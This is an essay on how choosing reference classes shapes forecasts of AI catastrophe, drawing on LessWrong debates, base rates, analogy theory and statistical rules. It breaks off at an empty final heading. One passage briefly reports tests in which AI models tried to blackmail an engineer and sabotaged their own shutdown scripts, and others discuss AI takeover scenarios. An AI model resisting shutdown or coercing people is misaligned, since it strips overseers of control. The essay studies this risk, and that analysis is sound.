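On 25 November 2009 a LessWrong user called taw posted *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*. taw liked Hanson's point that mainstream scientists are usually right and contrarians usually wrong, which lets outsiders guess the winner of a dispute without studying it. But taw wasn't sure where to put climate scientists. They were probably right if classed as mainstream scientists, much more likely to be completely wrong if classed as members of a "highly politicized science", and almost certainly wrong if classed as predictors of doom. taw saw no clear criterion for choosing among these classes, though Christiano has since proposed some rules. taw thought the problem went away only where people could agree on the class in advance, as they can when they forecast the cost of public projects.

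Yudkowsky wrote that a remarkable number of disputes between would-be rationalists end in "a game of reference class tennis". He suspected that people reach a judgement partly by intuition and then, when they have to explain it, point to cases that look similar. He advised looking inside the thing and working out what causes what. This is good advice about the climate, because the physics of greenhouse gases is much better evidence than the track record of contrarians. taw replied that people are so bad at such inside views that even a fairly bad reference class does better.

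Another reader imagined meeting a bear. A bear is a land mammal, and most land mammals aren't dangerous, but it is also a carnivorous predator, and most of those are. taw joked that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, so that class was even safer. Nobody facing a bear would need either statistic, because we know what its teeth and claws can do.

In January 2010 taw applied the method to AI. People have often believed that a new world was coming, good or evil, and taw put their success rate at zero, concluding that we shouldn't expect superhuman AI to bring one either. Yudkowsky answered by putting taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past. He gave that class a success rate of zero too, and told taw to make the next move.

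### What Yudkowsky meant by it

Yudkowsky explained "reference class tennis" more fully in 2012, during an argument about Karnofsky's tool AI. He described three features of it. People have many classes to choose from, and everyone favours a different one. The new case resembles the members of the class less than they resemble one another. People cite the class to end the discussion, as if things always turned out the same way.

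Forecasts about homework don't have these problems, because a student's next essay is much like the last few. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) compares predicting when the student will finish it to drawing another ball from a barrel after seeing many drawn.

He thought that advanced AI, by contrast, was far less like Google Maps or Yelp than those two were like each other. He also suspected that Karnofsky had picked the class to suit the conclusion, since plenty of software doesn't give advice. But he admitted that people could reasonably dispute how unusual AI is, and that he had found only small, forgivable signs that Karnofsky was trying to end the discussion.

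### A hundred inventions against a dozen species

Scott Alexander plays both sides of a short game of reference class tennis in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a 2023 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The post answers the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw what fire or the printing press would bring, that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either, and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander objected that "we have no idea what will happen" is no reason to think things will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, we would have no base rate for it, but we wouldn't conclude that it was harmless.

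Alexander then looked for a better argument on Cowen's behalf. People have made about a hundred major inventions since the start of agriculture and none has killed humanity, so the base rate of extinction is about 0 percent. He replied that an intelligent species has produced a more intelligent one about a dozen times, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*. Each time, he said, the successor wiped out its predecessor, so the base rate is about 100 percent.

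Correcting for the small numbers hardly narrows the gap. Laplace's rule of succession changes none in a hundred to 1/102, or about 1 percent, and twelve in twelve to 13/14, or about 93 percent. Each side could also dispute the other's count, since a hundred inventions is a round guess and some early humans may have evolved into their successors instead of dying out. But better counts probably wouldn't close the gap.

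Someone defending the comparison with inventions could then point out that no species designed its successor, whereas people design AI. The other side could reply that no invention on the list had aims of its own. These arguments are much better than the opening ones, because each rests on a feature that could change the outcome, and people can look for evidence about it. *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* makes this kind of argument. It grants that technology has been good for people overall but calls general AI "a new kind of entity", and it cites tests in which AI models tried to blackmail an engineer and sabotaged their own shutdown scripts.

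Alexander repeated the LessWrong view that "the only winning move is not to play". He reasoned that we would need arguments for preferring one base rate to another, so base rates don't make the question any easier. This seems right about his two classes. His own estimate of the risk was 33 percent, which neither class would produce.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

Hanson and Yudkowsky had this argument before anyone called it reference class tennis. Hanson suggested collecting all the events that someone had predicted and described as unlike anything before, and counting how many of them happened. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, told an email list that no past situation was similar enough to provide an outside view of when AI would arrive. He asked why we shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. The outside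 view had worked for Kahneman's curriculum, he said, because the reference class was obvious. If people invent a class when they already have an answer in mind, that answer will influence both their choice of class and the cases they remember.

Hanson replied that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He mentioned simple linear models, which often beat the sophisticated intuitions of people who know the details.

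In June 2008 Hanson published a forecast based on his growth modes, and warned readers to expect excuses for why the next change would be an exception. Yudkowsky responded with a parable in which Plato argues that death is just like sleep, and concludes that our souls live on in the house of Hades. Hanson said in the comments on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he had meant only that outside views deserve as much attention as inside views and tend to get less. He agreed that comparisons become harder as the differences grow, but saw no sharp point at which they become useless.

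Hanson made a better argument that November, in the debate collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He observed that whether something is similar to a hammer depends on why you want to know. Volume and mass matter if you want to carry it in a tool kit, and texture and colour matter if you want to hang it on the wall. So AI can differ from farming in many ways and still resemble it in the ways that matter for growth. To find those ways, Hanson relied on concepts that thousands of researchers had tested in studies of economic growth.

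Yudkowsky answered that we choose the right features by picturing what will happen. His example is a thin ten-foot pin, which has little volume or mass but would be very annoying to carry in a tool kit. We realise that shape matters too when we imagine trying to fit the pin in. In his view, anyone who groups AI with farming and industry is relying on a similar picture of what causes growth, and should state it explicitly.

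In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky described his own method, which was to reason about causes and settle for vague predictions. For example, human engineers produced Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Yudkowsky argued that if better-designed minds running a million times as fast replaced the engineers, progress ought to speed up, though he couldn't say by how much.

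In his 2010 post, Yudkowsky set out three rival classes and what each would lead us to expect:

| Player | Class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Nothing much happens |
| Hanson | Past jumps in the growth rate | The economy starts doubling every week or two |
| Yudkowsky | The origin of life and the start of human design | Anyone who expects things to go on much as before looks far too cautious |

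Whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that AI was similar to whichever reference class gave the correct forecast. Yudkowsky gave this as his reason for disliking reference class tennis, including his own contribution to it.

Hanson protested that he had never tried to end the discussion and had offered much more than one projection. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually didn't try to end it, but said that he had in the June 2008 post. Their exchange also showed that agreeing on a class might not settle the prediction. Hanson thought the obvious outside view of meeting aliens was the record of past contacts. Yudkowsky thought those contacts had become more peaceful as technology advanced, and asked why we shouldn't extend that trend and expect extremely peaceful aliens.

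Hanson was right that very different things can be worth comparing, and Yudkowsky was right that choosing the comparison requires knowing something about causes. The harder disagreement is about how far to trust causal reasoning that nobody can check for decades. The evidence for simple models comes mostly from problems that recur, and AI's arrival isn't one of them. But Yudkowsky admitted that he struggled to think of a historical case that had tested his method against extrapolating a trend. Hanson suggested collecting old disputes, recording what each style of analysis had predicted, and checking which turned out to be right. That would be a good way to make progress, though someone would still have to decide which disputes resembled this one.

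### Hospitals, Grok and 30,000 decades

These arguments now have a much larger audience. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned in September, after a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, that leading AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Some of those odds were 10 or 20 percent, and others were far higher.

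The specialists still disagreed about reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, had pointed to the hospital systems that failed to predict sepsis. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that clinical prediction tools of the 2010s were linear predictors, very different from today's language models. It also argued that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking only at the most conservative users, while the most aggressive ones would set the pace. It cited Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of vile messages. The company took it down briefly, but millions of people went on asking it factual questions afterwards.

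The reference class of cautious institutions is the better guide to when AI will transform medicine, but the class of the least careful users is more useful for judging any catastrophe that a single reckless company could cause.

*The Basic Argument for AI Safety* says we should allow at least a 1 percent chance of artificial superintelligence within five years. In January 2026 a reader, fergusq, used a much broader reference class to object that, out of all possible decades, each has only a very small chance of being the one when it arrives. How small that chance is depends heavily on where we start counting. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 30,000 decades, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of about 1 in 30,000. If we start with the first electronic computers in the 1940s, there have been about eight decades, and the chance is 1 in 10. The later start is surely better, because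 people without computers couldn't have built AI, so their failure to build it is very little evidence about whether companies that are trying will succeed.

### Is the label fair?

One reader of the 2012 exchange complained that Yudkowsky's definition made the players wrong by definition. Someone who chooses a class well and stays open to counterarguments isn't playing tennis, so anyone who calls an argument tennis has already judged it to be bad. Another reader thought the phrase could only be a slur. The objection is right about Yudkowsky's definition, so calling an argument tennis doesn't refute it. A neutral definition avoids the problem. If tennis is a dispute in which each side answers the other's class with its own and neither can settle which applies, careful people can end up playing it too.

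Someone else accused Yudkowsky of playing reference class tennis while pretending not to. They said he had put AI in the class of things that people understand best by studying the details and ignoring the track record. The reply was that, by the same logic, bald is a hair colour. Refusing to choose a class isn't the same as choosing one, but forecasting from the details is still a method, and Kahneman's team used it when they expected to finish their book in about two years. So the objection does show that people who refuse to choose a class must explain why we should trust their alternative, though it doesn't make any particular class more reliable.

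The best reason to keep using several classes is that they show what someone has to believe to reach a high or a low figure. Suppose a forecaster considers only Alexander's two classes, with the rates of 1 and 93 percent from Laplace's rule. If w is the probability that the species class is the right one, the risk is

0.93w + 0.01(1 − w)

To reach Alexander's 33 percent risk, a forecaster has to set w, the probability that AI belongs with the successor species, at about 0.35. A risk of 5 percent needs a w of about 0.04, and to get below 2 percent, the forecaster has to be about 99 percent sure that AI doesn't belong in that class.

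As with Freitas-Groff's larger set, a forecaster who gets a high figure from history must be giving most of the weight to the alarming classes. This objection also succeeds, although nobody can work out w from the base rates. If one person sets w at 0.01 and another at 0.35, they at least know that they disagree about how much AI will resemble a new species, so they no longer need to argue about the printing press.

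## Choosing a class by shared causes

Alexander's two classes each rest on a real similarity, since AI is an invention and might also outthink the people who made it. One way to choose between them is to ask which similarities affect the outcome. A forecaster works out which features made past cases go well or badly, then looks for cases that share those features with AI, whatever they look like or are called. Woloshin and colleagues relied on this kind of causal similarity when they classed a man who had recently quit smoking as a smoker, because he might well start again.

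### People on the Moon

The Earth and the Moon are both round, but this is not a good reason to think that the Moon has people too. People need air, which the Moon lacks, and a round shape doesn't help them breathe. Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, compared the Earth and the Moon in a table in a 1966 book, and Bartha (2015) reproduces the table in *Analogy in the natural sciences*.

Hesse thought a good analogy must meet three conditions. The two things must be observably alike in some way, the shared features must be causally connected with what we are inferring, and the new case must not lack anything essential. Inferring life on the Moon from life on Earth meets only the first condition. The two are similar in shape, but shape doesn't sustain life, and the Moon has no air.

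Her condition about causes may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Benjamin Franklin, who listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracted the electricity in his laboratory, so in 1749 he guessed that it would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve similarities and the attraction to pointed metal. But Franklin could test his guess, and proposed doing so. Forecasters can't run a trial of advanced AI's arrival, so they have a greater need than he did to understand the causes.

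The psychologist Dedre Gentner reached a similar view by studying how people understand analogies. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) points out that a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. It doesn't matter whether both are cylindrical. When people compare an atom to the solar system, they leave out the fact that the sun is hotter than the planets but carry over the fact that it is more massive, because mass helps explain why the planets orbit it.

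Closer resemblance to a past case doesn't always make the same outcome more likely. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars resembles Antarctica more today than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars was probably a better place for life. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a shared feature makes the outcome more or less likely.

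Bartha has proposed two tests for arguments by analogy. First, the known case must show a clear connection between the shared features and the outcome. Second, the new case must have no known difference that would break that connection. The gorilla argument does fairly well on the first test, since human intelligence plainly helped to give people power over gorillas. It is more vulnerable on the second, because people design AI systems and gorillas had no such role in producing us.

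People don't usually choose comparisons this carefully. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment in which people had to make a persuasive comparison for a situation and could draw on films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Each situation had the same underlying structure as one of the films. When the two were also similar on the surface, 70 percent of people used the film, but when they weren't, only 30 percent did. If forecasters are similar, software will remind them of other software, whether or not that is the best guide to the danger.

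### Seventeen disasters

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt collected the worst disasters in history, worked out what had caused them, and then asked whether AI had anything in common with the causes. Using Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, he found 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity. Seventeen of them killed at least 1 percent in less than a decade.

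Steinhardt's *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the same study, lists all 17. They are eight famines, five epidemics and four wars, although his text swaps the figures for epidemics and wars. The Black Death was the worst, killing 27 percent of humanity, followed by the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century, which killed 15 percent. Every other event on the list killed less than 5 percent.

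Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, which is about 2 percent a year. None of those eleven killed 10 percent of humanity, so Steinhardt had to extrapolate a rate for disasters of that size. He noticed that the chance of a disaster was roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of humanity it killed. A disaster ten times as deadly should then be a tenth as common, which gives 0.2 percent a year. Over 25 years, the chance is

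0.002 × 25 = 0.05

or 5 percent.

The lack of any such disaster since 1500 is weak evidence against this. If each of the eleven had a one in ten chance of killing 10 percent of humanity, the chance that none would is 0.9¹¹, or about 31 percent. A direct count of two such disasters in the past 2,000 years gives a rate of 0.1 percent a year, half of Steinhardt's. He suspects that the older records are incomplete, so the true rate could be higher. But it may have fallen recently, since nine famines killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity in the first half of the twentieth century and only one did in the second half.

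No technology directly caused any of the 17. Steinhardt concludes that being a new technology can't by itself raise the risk far above the base rate, and that we should look for technologies that share features with the things that did cause disasters. He adds the causes of animal extinctions and finds three main groups:

- large natural events, such as droughts and changes in climate
- new self-replicators (things that make copies of themselves), such as germs and invasive species
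- coordinated groups of people who want land, resources or power

He explains that these three keep appearing because something can do damage across the world only if it starts out very large or has a way to spread. A drought can cover a continent from the beginning, while a virus spreads by multiplying and an army by recruiting. The causes also combine. Famine had already weakened many Europeans when the Black Death arrived.

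### Why most predators and germs don't wipe out their victims

A list of features that disasters share isn't enough, because harmless things may have them too. The common cold, for example, also replicates itself. Steinhardt partly deals with this problem by asking why extinctions are rare.

Most predators don't exterminate their prey, for two reasons. The prey evolve defences, and evolve them faster when the predator is more dangerous. If the prey become scarce anyway, the predators starve and the prey recover. Humans escaped both limits because they reached Australia and the Americas too quickly for the animals there to adapt, and could eat something else when one species became scarce.

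Germs have a similar limit, since a germ that kills too many of its hosts can't keep spreading. The germs most likely to cause extinction can stay infectious for a long time or live in another species that tolerates them better. So the typical cause of extinction, apart from natural disasters, is a newcomer that its victims haven't adapted to and that doesn't need them to multiply. This seems to be the study's most useful result, because it explains the harmless cases as well as the harmful ones.

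Steinhardt thinks AI has several of the dangerous features. It can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data. Developers might train AI systems to coordinate in groups of any size, whereas people evolved to coordinate in groups of about 150. AI could also cause political unrest by putting people out of work. But earlier technologies haven't caused such disasters, and AI might help with famine and climate change or calm politics by making people richer. Steinhardt gives these reassuring points less weight because many technologies share them, while almost none can copy themselves and coordinate in groups.

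He expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5 percent chance that something kills at least a tenth of humanity within 25 years. This was his own judgement in 2023, and he left his reasons for another essay. To calculate such a number from history, he would have needed to count all the self-replicators and coordinated groups that did little harm. There have been far too many germs, clubs and trading companies for anyone to count. His figure covers only deaths, so it leaves out a future in which people survive but lose power.

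### Six features of the five cases

We can compare the five cases for AI in a similar way. In the table below, the newcomer is whatever arrived or emerged, and the affected group is whoever had to live with the results. The entries are rough. Human evolution has dashes in some cells because it has no affected group in this sense.

| Newcomer | Acts on its own goals | Copies itself | Made and selected by the affected group | Depends on the affected group | Speed of change | Time to adapt |
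|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | No, except animals | No, except crops and animals | Mostly | Yes | Decades or longer | Usually enough |
| Industrial machines | No | No | By employers, not workers | Yes, for labour | Decades | Too little for many workers |
| Humans among large mammals | Yes | Yes | No | No, they had other food | Centuries to millennia | Too little to evolve defences |
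| Technologically stronger societies | Yes | Yes, slowly | No | Often | Years to centuries | Enough for Japan, too little for the Aztecs |
| The first humans | Yes | Yes | – | – | Hundreds of thousands of years | – |
| Advanced AI | Disputed | Yes | Yes, by a few companies | At first | Disputed | Disputed |

Comparing cases that differ in one feature can suggest what that feature does. For example, the Spaniards in Mexico needed native workers, the British in Tasmania didn't, and only the Tasmanians came close to dying out. So a newcomer's need for labour may protect people from extermination, though not from mass death or conquest. This pair of cases is only weak evidence, because Tasmania also had a far smaller population to begin with.

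If advanced AI has goals of its own, it will resemble the human hunters and the colonial powers in that respect. But people make it and supply its electricity, as they do with ordinary machines. No other row in the table matches AI on every feature, so a forecaster can't copy the base rate from the nearest one. The table is more useful for asking whether making a newcomer, and having it depend on them, keeps people safe when it has goals of its own.

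Sorting by features also brings up cases that are easy to miss under the usual labels. In the thirteenth century the sultans of Egypt bought young slaves, trained them as cavalry and relied on them in war. In 1250 these soldiers, the Mamluks, killed the new sultan, and they went on to rule the country for more than 250 years. The sultans had chosen and trained their soldiers much as breeders choose and train dogs, but the Mamluks, unlike dogs, were as intelligent as their masters and had the weapons.

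### Disagreeing about the table

Choosing the columns requires a theory of what causes disasters. Steinhardt's theory is about size, copying and coordination. Russell would add intelligence, which would make AI look much less like the Black Death. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask whether people must adopt the newcomer before it can do much harm. Steinhardt acknowledges that his study reveals little about intelligence. He looked for research on whether cleverer species drive more of their neighbours extinct, and the closest he found was a claim that cleverer mammals were less likely to die out when humans spread across the world. That claim is about the victims, so there is very little data on the feature of AI that worries many people most.

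Two people who agree on the columns may still fill them in differently. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists three reasons people give for expecting superhuman AI to pursue goals: systems that pursue goals are valuable, training may produce them even if nobody intends it, and a system that pursues goals a little may come to do so more strongly. Someone who finds these convincing will write "yes" where the table has "disputed", while Karnofsky's tool argument supports a "no". On dependence, two people may agree about the facts but have different decades in mind, so that one writes "yes" because people run the power stations and the other writes "no" because robots could eventually run them.

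A class also shrinks with each feature we require. If the newcomer must have its own goals and copy itself, the class includes thousands of invasive species and many empires. If the affected group must also have made and selected the newcomer, mostly domesticated animals remain. If the newcomer must also be better than its makers at most intellectual work, the class is empty, so a forecaster who insists on a perfect match has no base rate.

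If we knew every feature that determined the outcome, one past case that matched on all of them would be enough to predict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a second-hand car whose value to a buyer depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. We could infer that value from a single sale of a car that matched on all six. For AI, we don't know that the six features in the table determine the outcome, and we have no matching case.

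The method still improves the argument, because people can investigate a feature more easily than a label. Researchers can test whether AI systems pursue goals that nobody gave them, and engineers can work out how long a data centre would run without human staff, but no experiment could show whether AI is "really" more like the printing press or *Homo erectus*. People who disagree about a feature can also say what evidence would change their minds. This works less well for features of future systems, such as how fast they will improve. Agreement on the whole table wouldn't produce a probability, but it would show which facts a forecast depends on.

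### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Some critics would prefer to give up most of these comparisons. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, argues that people treat analogies as arguments when most of them establish almost nothing about how real AI systems work. He also thinks people choose them for the picture they create. For example, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra relayed a comparison between training an AI and raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when it is young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever, which would create a more reassuring picture.

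He accepts that the chimpanzee illustrates how an AI could be dangerous, but he denies that it is evidence that one will be. He would rather people argued about AI directly. He makes an exception for comparisons that establish a base rate, provided people look for all the relevant cases rather than picking the ones that suit them.

This is a fair criticism of many famous comparisons, including Hawking's remark about Columbus. But arguing about AI directly doesn't avoid comparisons. Barnett expects AI systems to develop within our society, with people choosing the helpful ones and regulators watching more closely as the effects increase. He calls this a fairly simple extension of existing trends, so he is using today's AI as the reference class for more capable AI. It is probably a better class than chimpanzees, because the same companies will build both with related methods. But we can't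 learn from it whether the trend will continue once AI systems are too capable for people to correct.

Causal similarity also answers his question about the retriever. People have bred dogs to be friendly for thousands of years, and nobody has done this with chimpanzees. AI developers select for helpful behaviour, so in this respect the retriever is the better comparison. However, an adult chimpanzee can easily overpower its owner, which makes it the better comparison for anyone who expects AI to become more powerful than people. The two sides can then move from comparing animals to asking whether selection for good behaviour still works on something that can outwit the people doing the selecting.

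## Formal rules for choosing or combining classes

Anyone who compares AI with chimpanzees or golden retrievers still has to judge which features matter. A formal rule would remove some of that judgement by selecting a class regardless of what people think about AI. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed several such rules, mostly for fields with plenty of records, like insurance, medicine and law.

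### The narrowest class with reliable records

The best-known rule, Reichenbach's, is to base the probability on the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, explains it with a neighbour's dachshund called Flint. If 5 percent of dogs have fleas, Flint has a 5 percent chance of having them. But if we also have a different figure for dachshunds, we should use that one.

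For AI, the rule favours general-purpose technologies over technologies as a whole, which excludes things like toothbrushes. But someone still has to decide how many cases make a statistic reliable. None of the 24 general-purpose technologies wiped out humanity, but if each had carried a 12 percent risk of doing so, humanity would have had about a 5 percent chance of surviving them all (0.88²⁴). Ruling out a 1 percent risk with the same confidence would take 299 cases without an extinction, and no list of technologies comparable to AI is nearly that long.

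The rule also fails when classes overlap, as they did for Venn's consumptive Englishman. Thorn supposes that 60 percent of small-breed dogs live to at least twelve but only 40 percent of boarhounds do, and that Flint is both. Without records for dachshunds like Flint, Reichenbach advised making no judgement. Thorn thinks it reasonable to conclude that Flint's chance is between 40 and 60 percent. Even that range could be wrong, because small boarhounds might outlive both other small dogs and other boarhounds. For Alexander's two classes, past inventions and successor species, the same reasoning puts the risk between 1 and 93 percent, and that range could be wrong for the same reason.

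People can also rig a narrow class by choosing members for their outcome. Flint belongs to the class made up of Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve. We know that almost none of its members reach twelve, but this is no evidence about how long Flint will live. Philosophers usually respond that the class has to be a natural one, and Thorn complains that they haven't explained what this means. The flaw is easy to see in the dachshund example, but Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque form a rather similar class if someone picks them because they won.

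### Splitting a class until nothing changes

Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, proposed using the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that dividing it further would not change how often the outcome occurs. Under this rule, we would group large and small dogs together if they get fleas equally often, which gives us more cases to use, and separate them if they don't.

The large mammals fail this test, since Australia lost 88 percent of its genera and Africa only 21 percent. The colonised countries fail it too, because distance from Europe affected the outcome. We can divide these classes further, but there is always another feature to divide them by. Salmon's condition covers every possible way of dividing a class, so no finite amount of data can confirm that a class meets it, as *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) points out.

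Inventions raise the opposite difficulty. None has killed everyone, so the observed rate of extinction is zero however we group them, and the record can't show which features matter. If we relied on the record alone, we would have to treat all inventions as one homogeneous class, which would again include toothbrushes.

### Cancer, heroin and extinct mammals

Lawyers often face this problem. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, imagines a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and tries to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants the court to compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, because their normal risk is low. The defendant points out that she smokes, which suggests comparing her with smokers instead. A jury would reject a class of women who like sushi and drive red cars, but both the woman's class and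 the class of smokers are plausible.

Cheng proposes treating the choice of reference class as a problem of statistical model selection. Suppose we have data on some students' study hours and grades. A straight line may miss a real bend in the data. A very wiggly curve can pass close to every point, but it fits chance features of these particular students and will predict other students' grades badly. In Cheng's view, a class that is too broad has the same fault as the straight line, and one that is too narrow has the same fault as the wiggly curve.

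Statisticians have formulas for striking the balance. A common one is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of quantities we estimate from the data, and L is the probability the fitted model gives to the data. A lower score is better, so an extra class is worth adding only if it improves the fit enough to offset the larger k.

The large mammals make a good test. The counts for the five continents add up to 197 genera, with some genera counted on more than one continent. We can give them all one extinction rate, or give separate rates to two groups or to all five continents:

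| Classes | Estimated share lost | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| All continents together | 59% | 268.1 |
| Australia and the Americas; Eurasia and Africa | 80%; 26% | 212.5 |
| Each continent separately | 21% to 88% | 214.2 |

Two classes do far better than one and slightly better than five. The calculation treats the genera as independent, which is only roughly true. But the result makes sense, because the animals of Africa and Eurasia had lived with earlier kinds of human.

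We still don't know which of the two classes people facing AI would belong to. Like the African elephants with humans, we are living beside AI as it becomes more capable. But the elephants had millions of years to get used to humans, so we may be more like the ground sloths of South America. We can't use AIC to settle this, because AI isn't in the data. We can't use it to choose between mammals and inventions either, because AIC scores are comparable only for models of the same data.

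Cheng says nobody has worked out how to find the single best model, but a court only needs to decide which side's reference class is better.

In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, the mathematician James Franklin (2010) recommends what he considers a simpler method, which is to find the features correlated with the outcome and then use past cases that share all of them with the new one. He discusses Charles Shonubi, a drug smuggler whose sentence depended on how much heroin he had carried through a New York airport on seven earlier trips. The court estimated this from the average for other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector, but nobody thought the court should use the amounts carried by other toll collectors.

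Sometimes, as with advanced AI, no past case shares all the relevant features. Franklin gives the example of estimating how likely a Texan philosopher is to be a millionaire when 99 percent of Texans but only 1 percent of philosophers are millionaires, and nobody has figures for Texan philosophers. He calls the problem of combining such figures unsolved.

### Hájek's argument that nobody escapes

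All of these rules start from frequencies, but the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that other definitions of probability also have a reference class problem. Some philosophers define a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, but they have to specify which features count as part of the set-up. Others define it as the support that evidence gives to a conclusion, and that support changes with the evidence they include.

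A third group treats probabilities as degrees of belief. If any consistent set of beliefs is acceptable, one person can give AI a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, another can give it 93 percent, and neither has made a mistake. This avoids the reference class problem, but only by making the number useless as advice. If we ask people to base their beliefs on the record, they have to choose which part of the record to use, which is the reference class problem again. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan 2023) makes a similar objection to a proposal that doctors interpret a patient's probabilities as degrees of belief.

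Hájek concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. On this view, AI has no single probability of killing everyone, only one probability given that it is a new invention, another given that it is a more capable agent, and so on. The figures of 1 and 93 percent then don't contradict each other, just as the death rates for smokers and for 60-year-olds don't. But Hájek recognised that people still need to know which conditional probability to act on. The natural choice is the probability given everything we know, but no past case matches everything we know about AI.

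### Thirty-four thousand patients

The problem gets much easier when people make thousands of predictions and see how they turn out. Roth and Tolbert describe a hospital that predicts how likely each patient is to be readmitted. They call a model consistent with a class of patients if its average prediction for them is close to the share who were readmitted. A model is multicalibrated if it is consistent with every class on a chosen list, even when the classes overlap. So the hospital doesn't have to choose between treating a patient as a smoker and treating them as a diabetic, because its predictions have to be right on average for both groups.

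Computer scientists have shown how to build such a model. They check each class, and if its average prediction is too high or too low, they shift the predictions for everyone in that class. Then they check again, because correcting one class may make the average for another wrong. Each sufficiently large correction lowers the model's average squared error by at least a fixed amount, and that error can't go below zero, so the process has to end.

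Two multicalibrated models can still disagree about individual patients. Roth and Tolbert propose treating the patients on whom they disagree as a new class. Suppose that for a group of 1,000 patients, one model predicts an average readmission rate of 10 percent and the other predicts 30 percent. Whatever the actual rate, at least one model will be off by 10 percentage points or more. If 270 of the patients are readmitted, the hospital should raise the first model's predictions for the group by 17 points and lower the second's by 3. It then repeats the process with other groups on which the models disagree, making both more accurate, until large disagreements are rare.

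The number of patients needed grows in proportion to

√E × ln(1/δ) / ε^3.5

where E is the squared error of the worse model at the start, δ is the chance that the method fails, and ε sets both how far apart the final predictions may be and how often they may be further apart than that. In Roth and Tolbert's example, E is 0.1 and the other two are 0.05. The models should then end up within 5 percentage points of each other for 95 percent of patients, with 95 percent confidence. This takes about 800 rounds and 34,000 patients, leaving out a constant factor. Halving ε would take about eleven times as many patients. The requirement doesn't grow with the complexity of the models or with how much the hospital records about each person.

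We have no completed cases of advanced AI, and the first may be the only one. If everyone died, nobody could correct the model that had predicted safety. Survival would be some evidence against the figure of 93 percent, but it would hardly help us choose between 1 percent and 10. Roth and Tolbert say that their method can't solve the problem for a single prediction. AI companies could use it for events that happen often, such as an agent ignoring an instruction. That would improve forecasts about the next instruction, but forecasters would still have to decide how much frequent small failures reveal about the risk of a catastrophe.

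### Christiano's rules for an argument

Christiano, who later argued that AI would improve gradually, proposed settling disputes about reference classes with general rules of induction. In *Induction* (2013), he considers whether a forecaster should put a future war in the huge class of all wars or the tiny class of wars between nuclear powers. A war today would be much more dangerous than one in 1500, but the old wars are still evidence.

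In his scheme, each side has to state its generalisation as a hypothesis. A hypothesis starts with a weight of

e^(−K)

where K measures how long it takes to describe, so simpler hypotheses start ahead. We then multiply this weight by the probability that the hypothesis gives to what has happened so far. Consider two hypotheses about inventions:

- No invention wipes out humanity.
- No invention wipes out humanity unless it can outthink people.

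Both hypotheses fit the historical record perfectly, so their probabilities differ only because of their length. If the longer one takes five more units to describe, it starts out 148 times less likely, and a person considering only these two should give it a probability of 0.7 percent. But the difference in length depends on the language used to describe them. Someone whose language already has a short word for "can outthink people" might need only one extra unit, and would give the longer hypothesis 27 percent.

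Christiano says that when two people disagree about which hypothesis is simpler, one of them must find some concept simple that the other finds complicated. He says they should then argue about whether that concept explains enough to be worth defining. The person worried about AI could say that the ability to outthink others also helps explain what happened to the moas, so we need the concept anyway. The sceptic could reply that chimpanzees can outthink mice but have never controlled them.

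In theory, the two could restate everything in a bare logical language, where their disagreements about simplicity should be small. Christiano admits that this is unworkable, because our concepts are far too complicated to spell out, and offers it as an ideal to appeal to in arguments. This is less ambitious than a rule for choosing classes, but it gives the two a better option than proposing another class.

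### Using several classes at once

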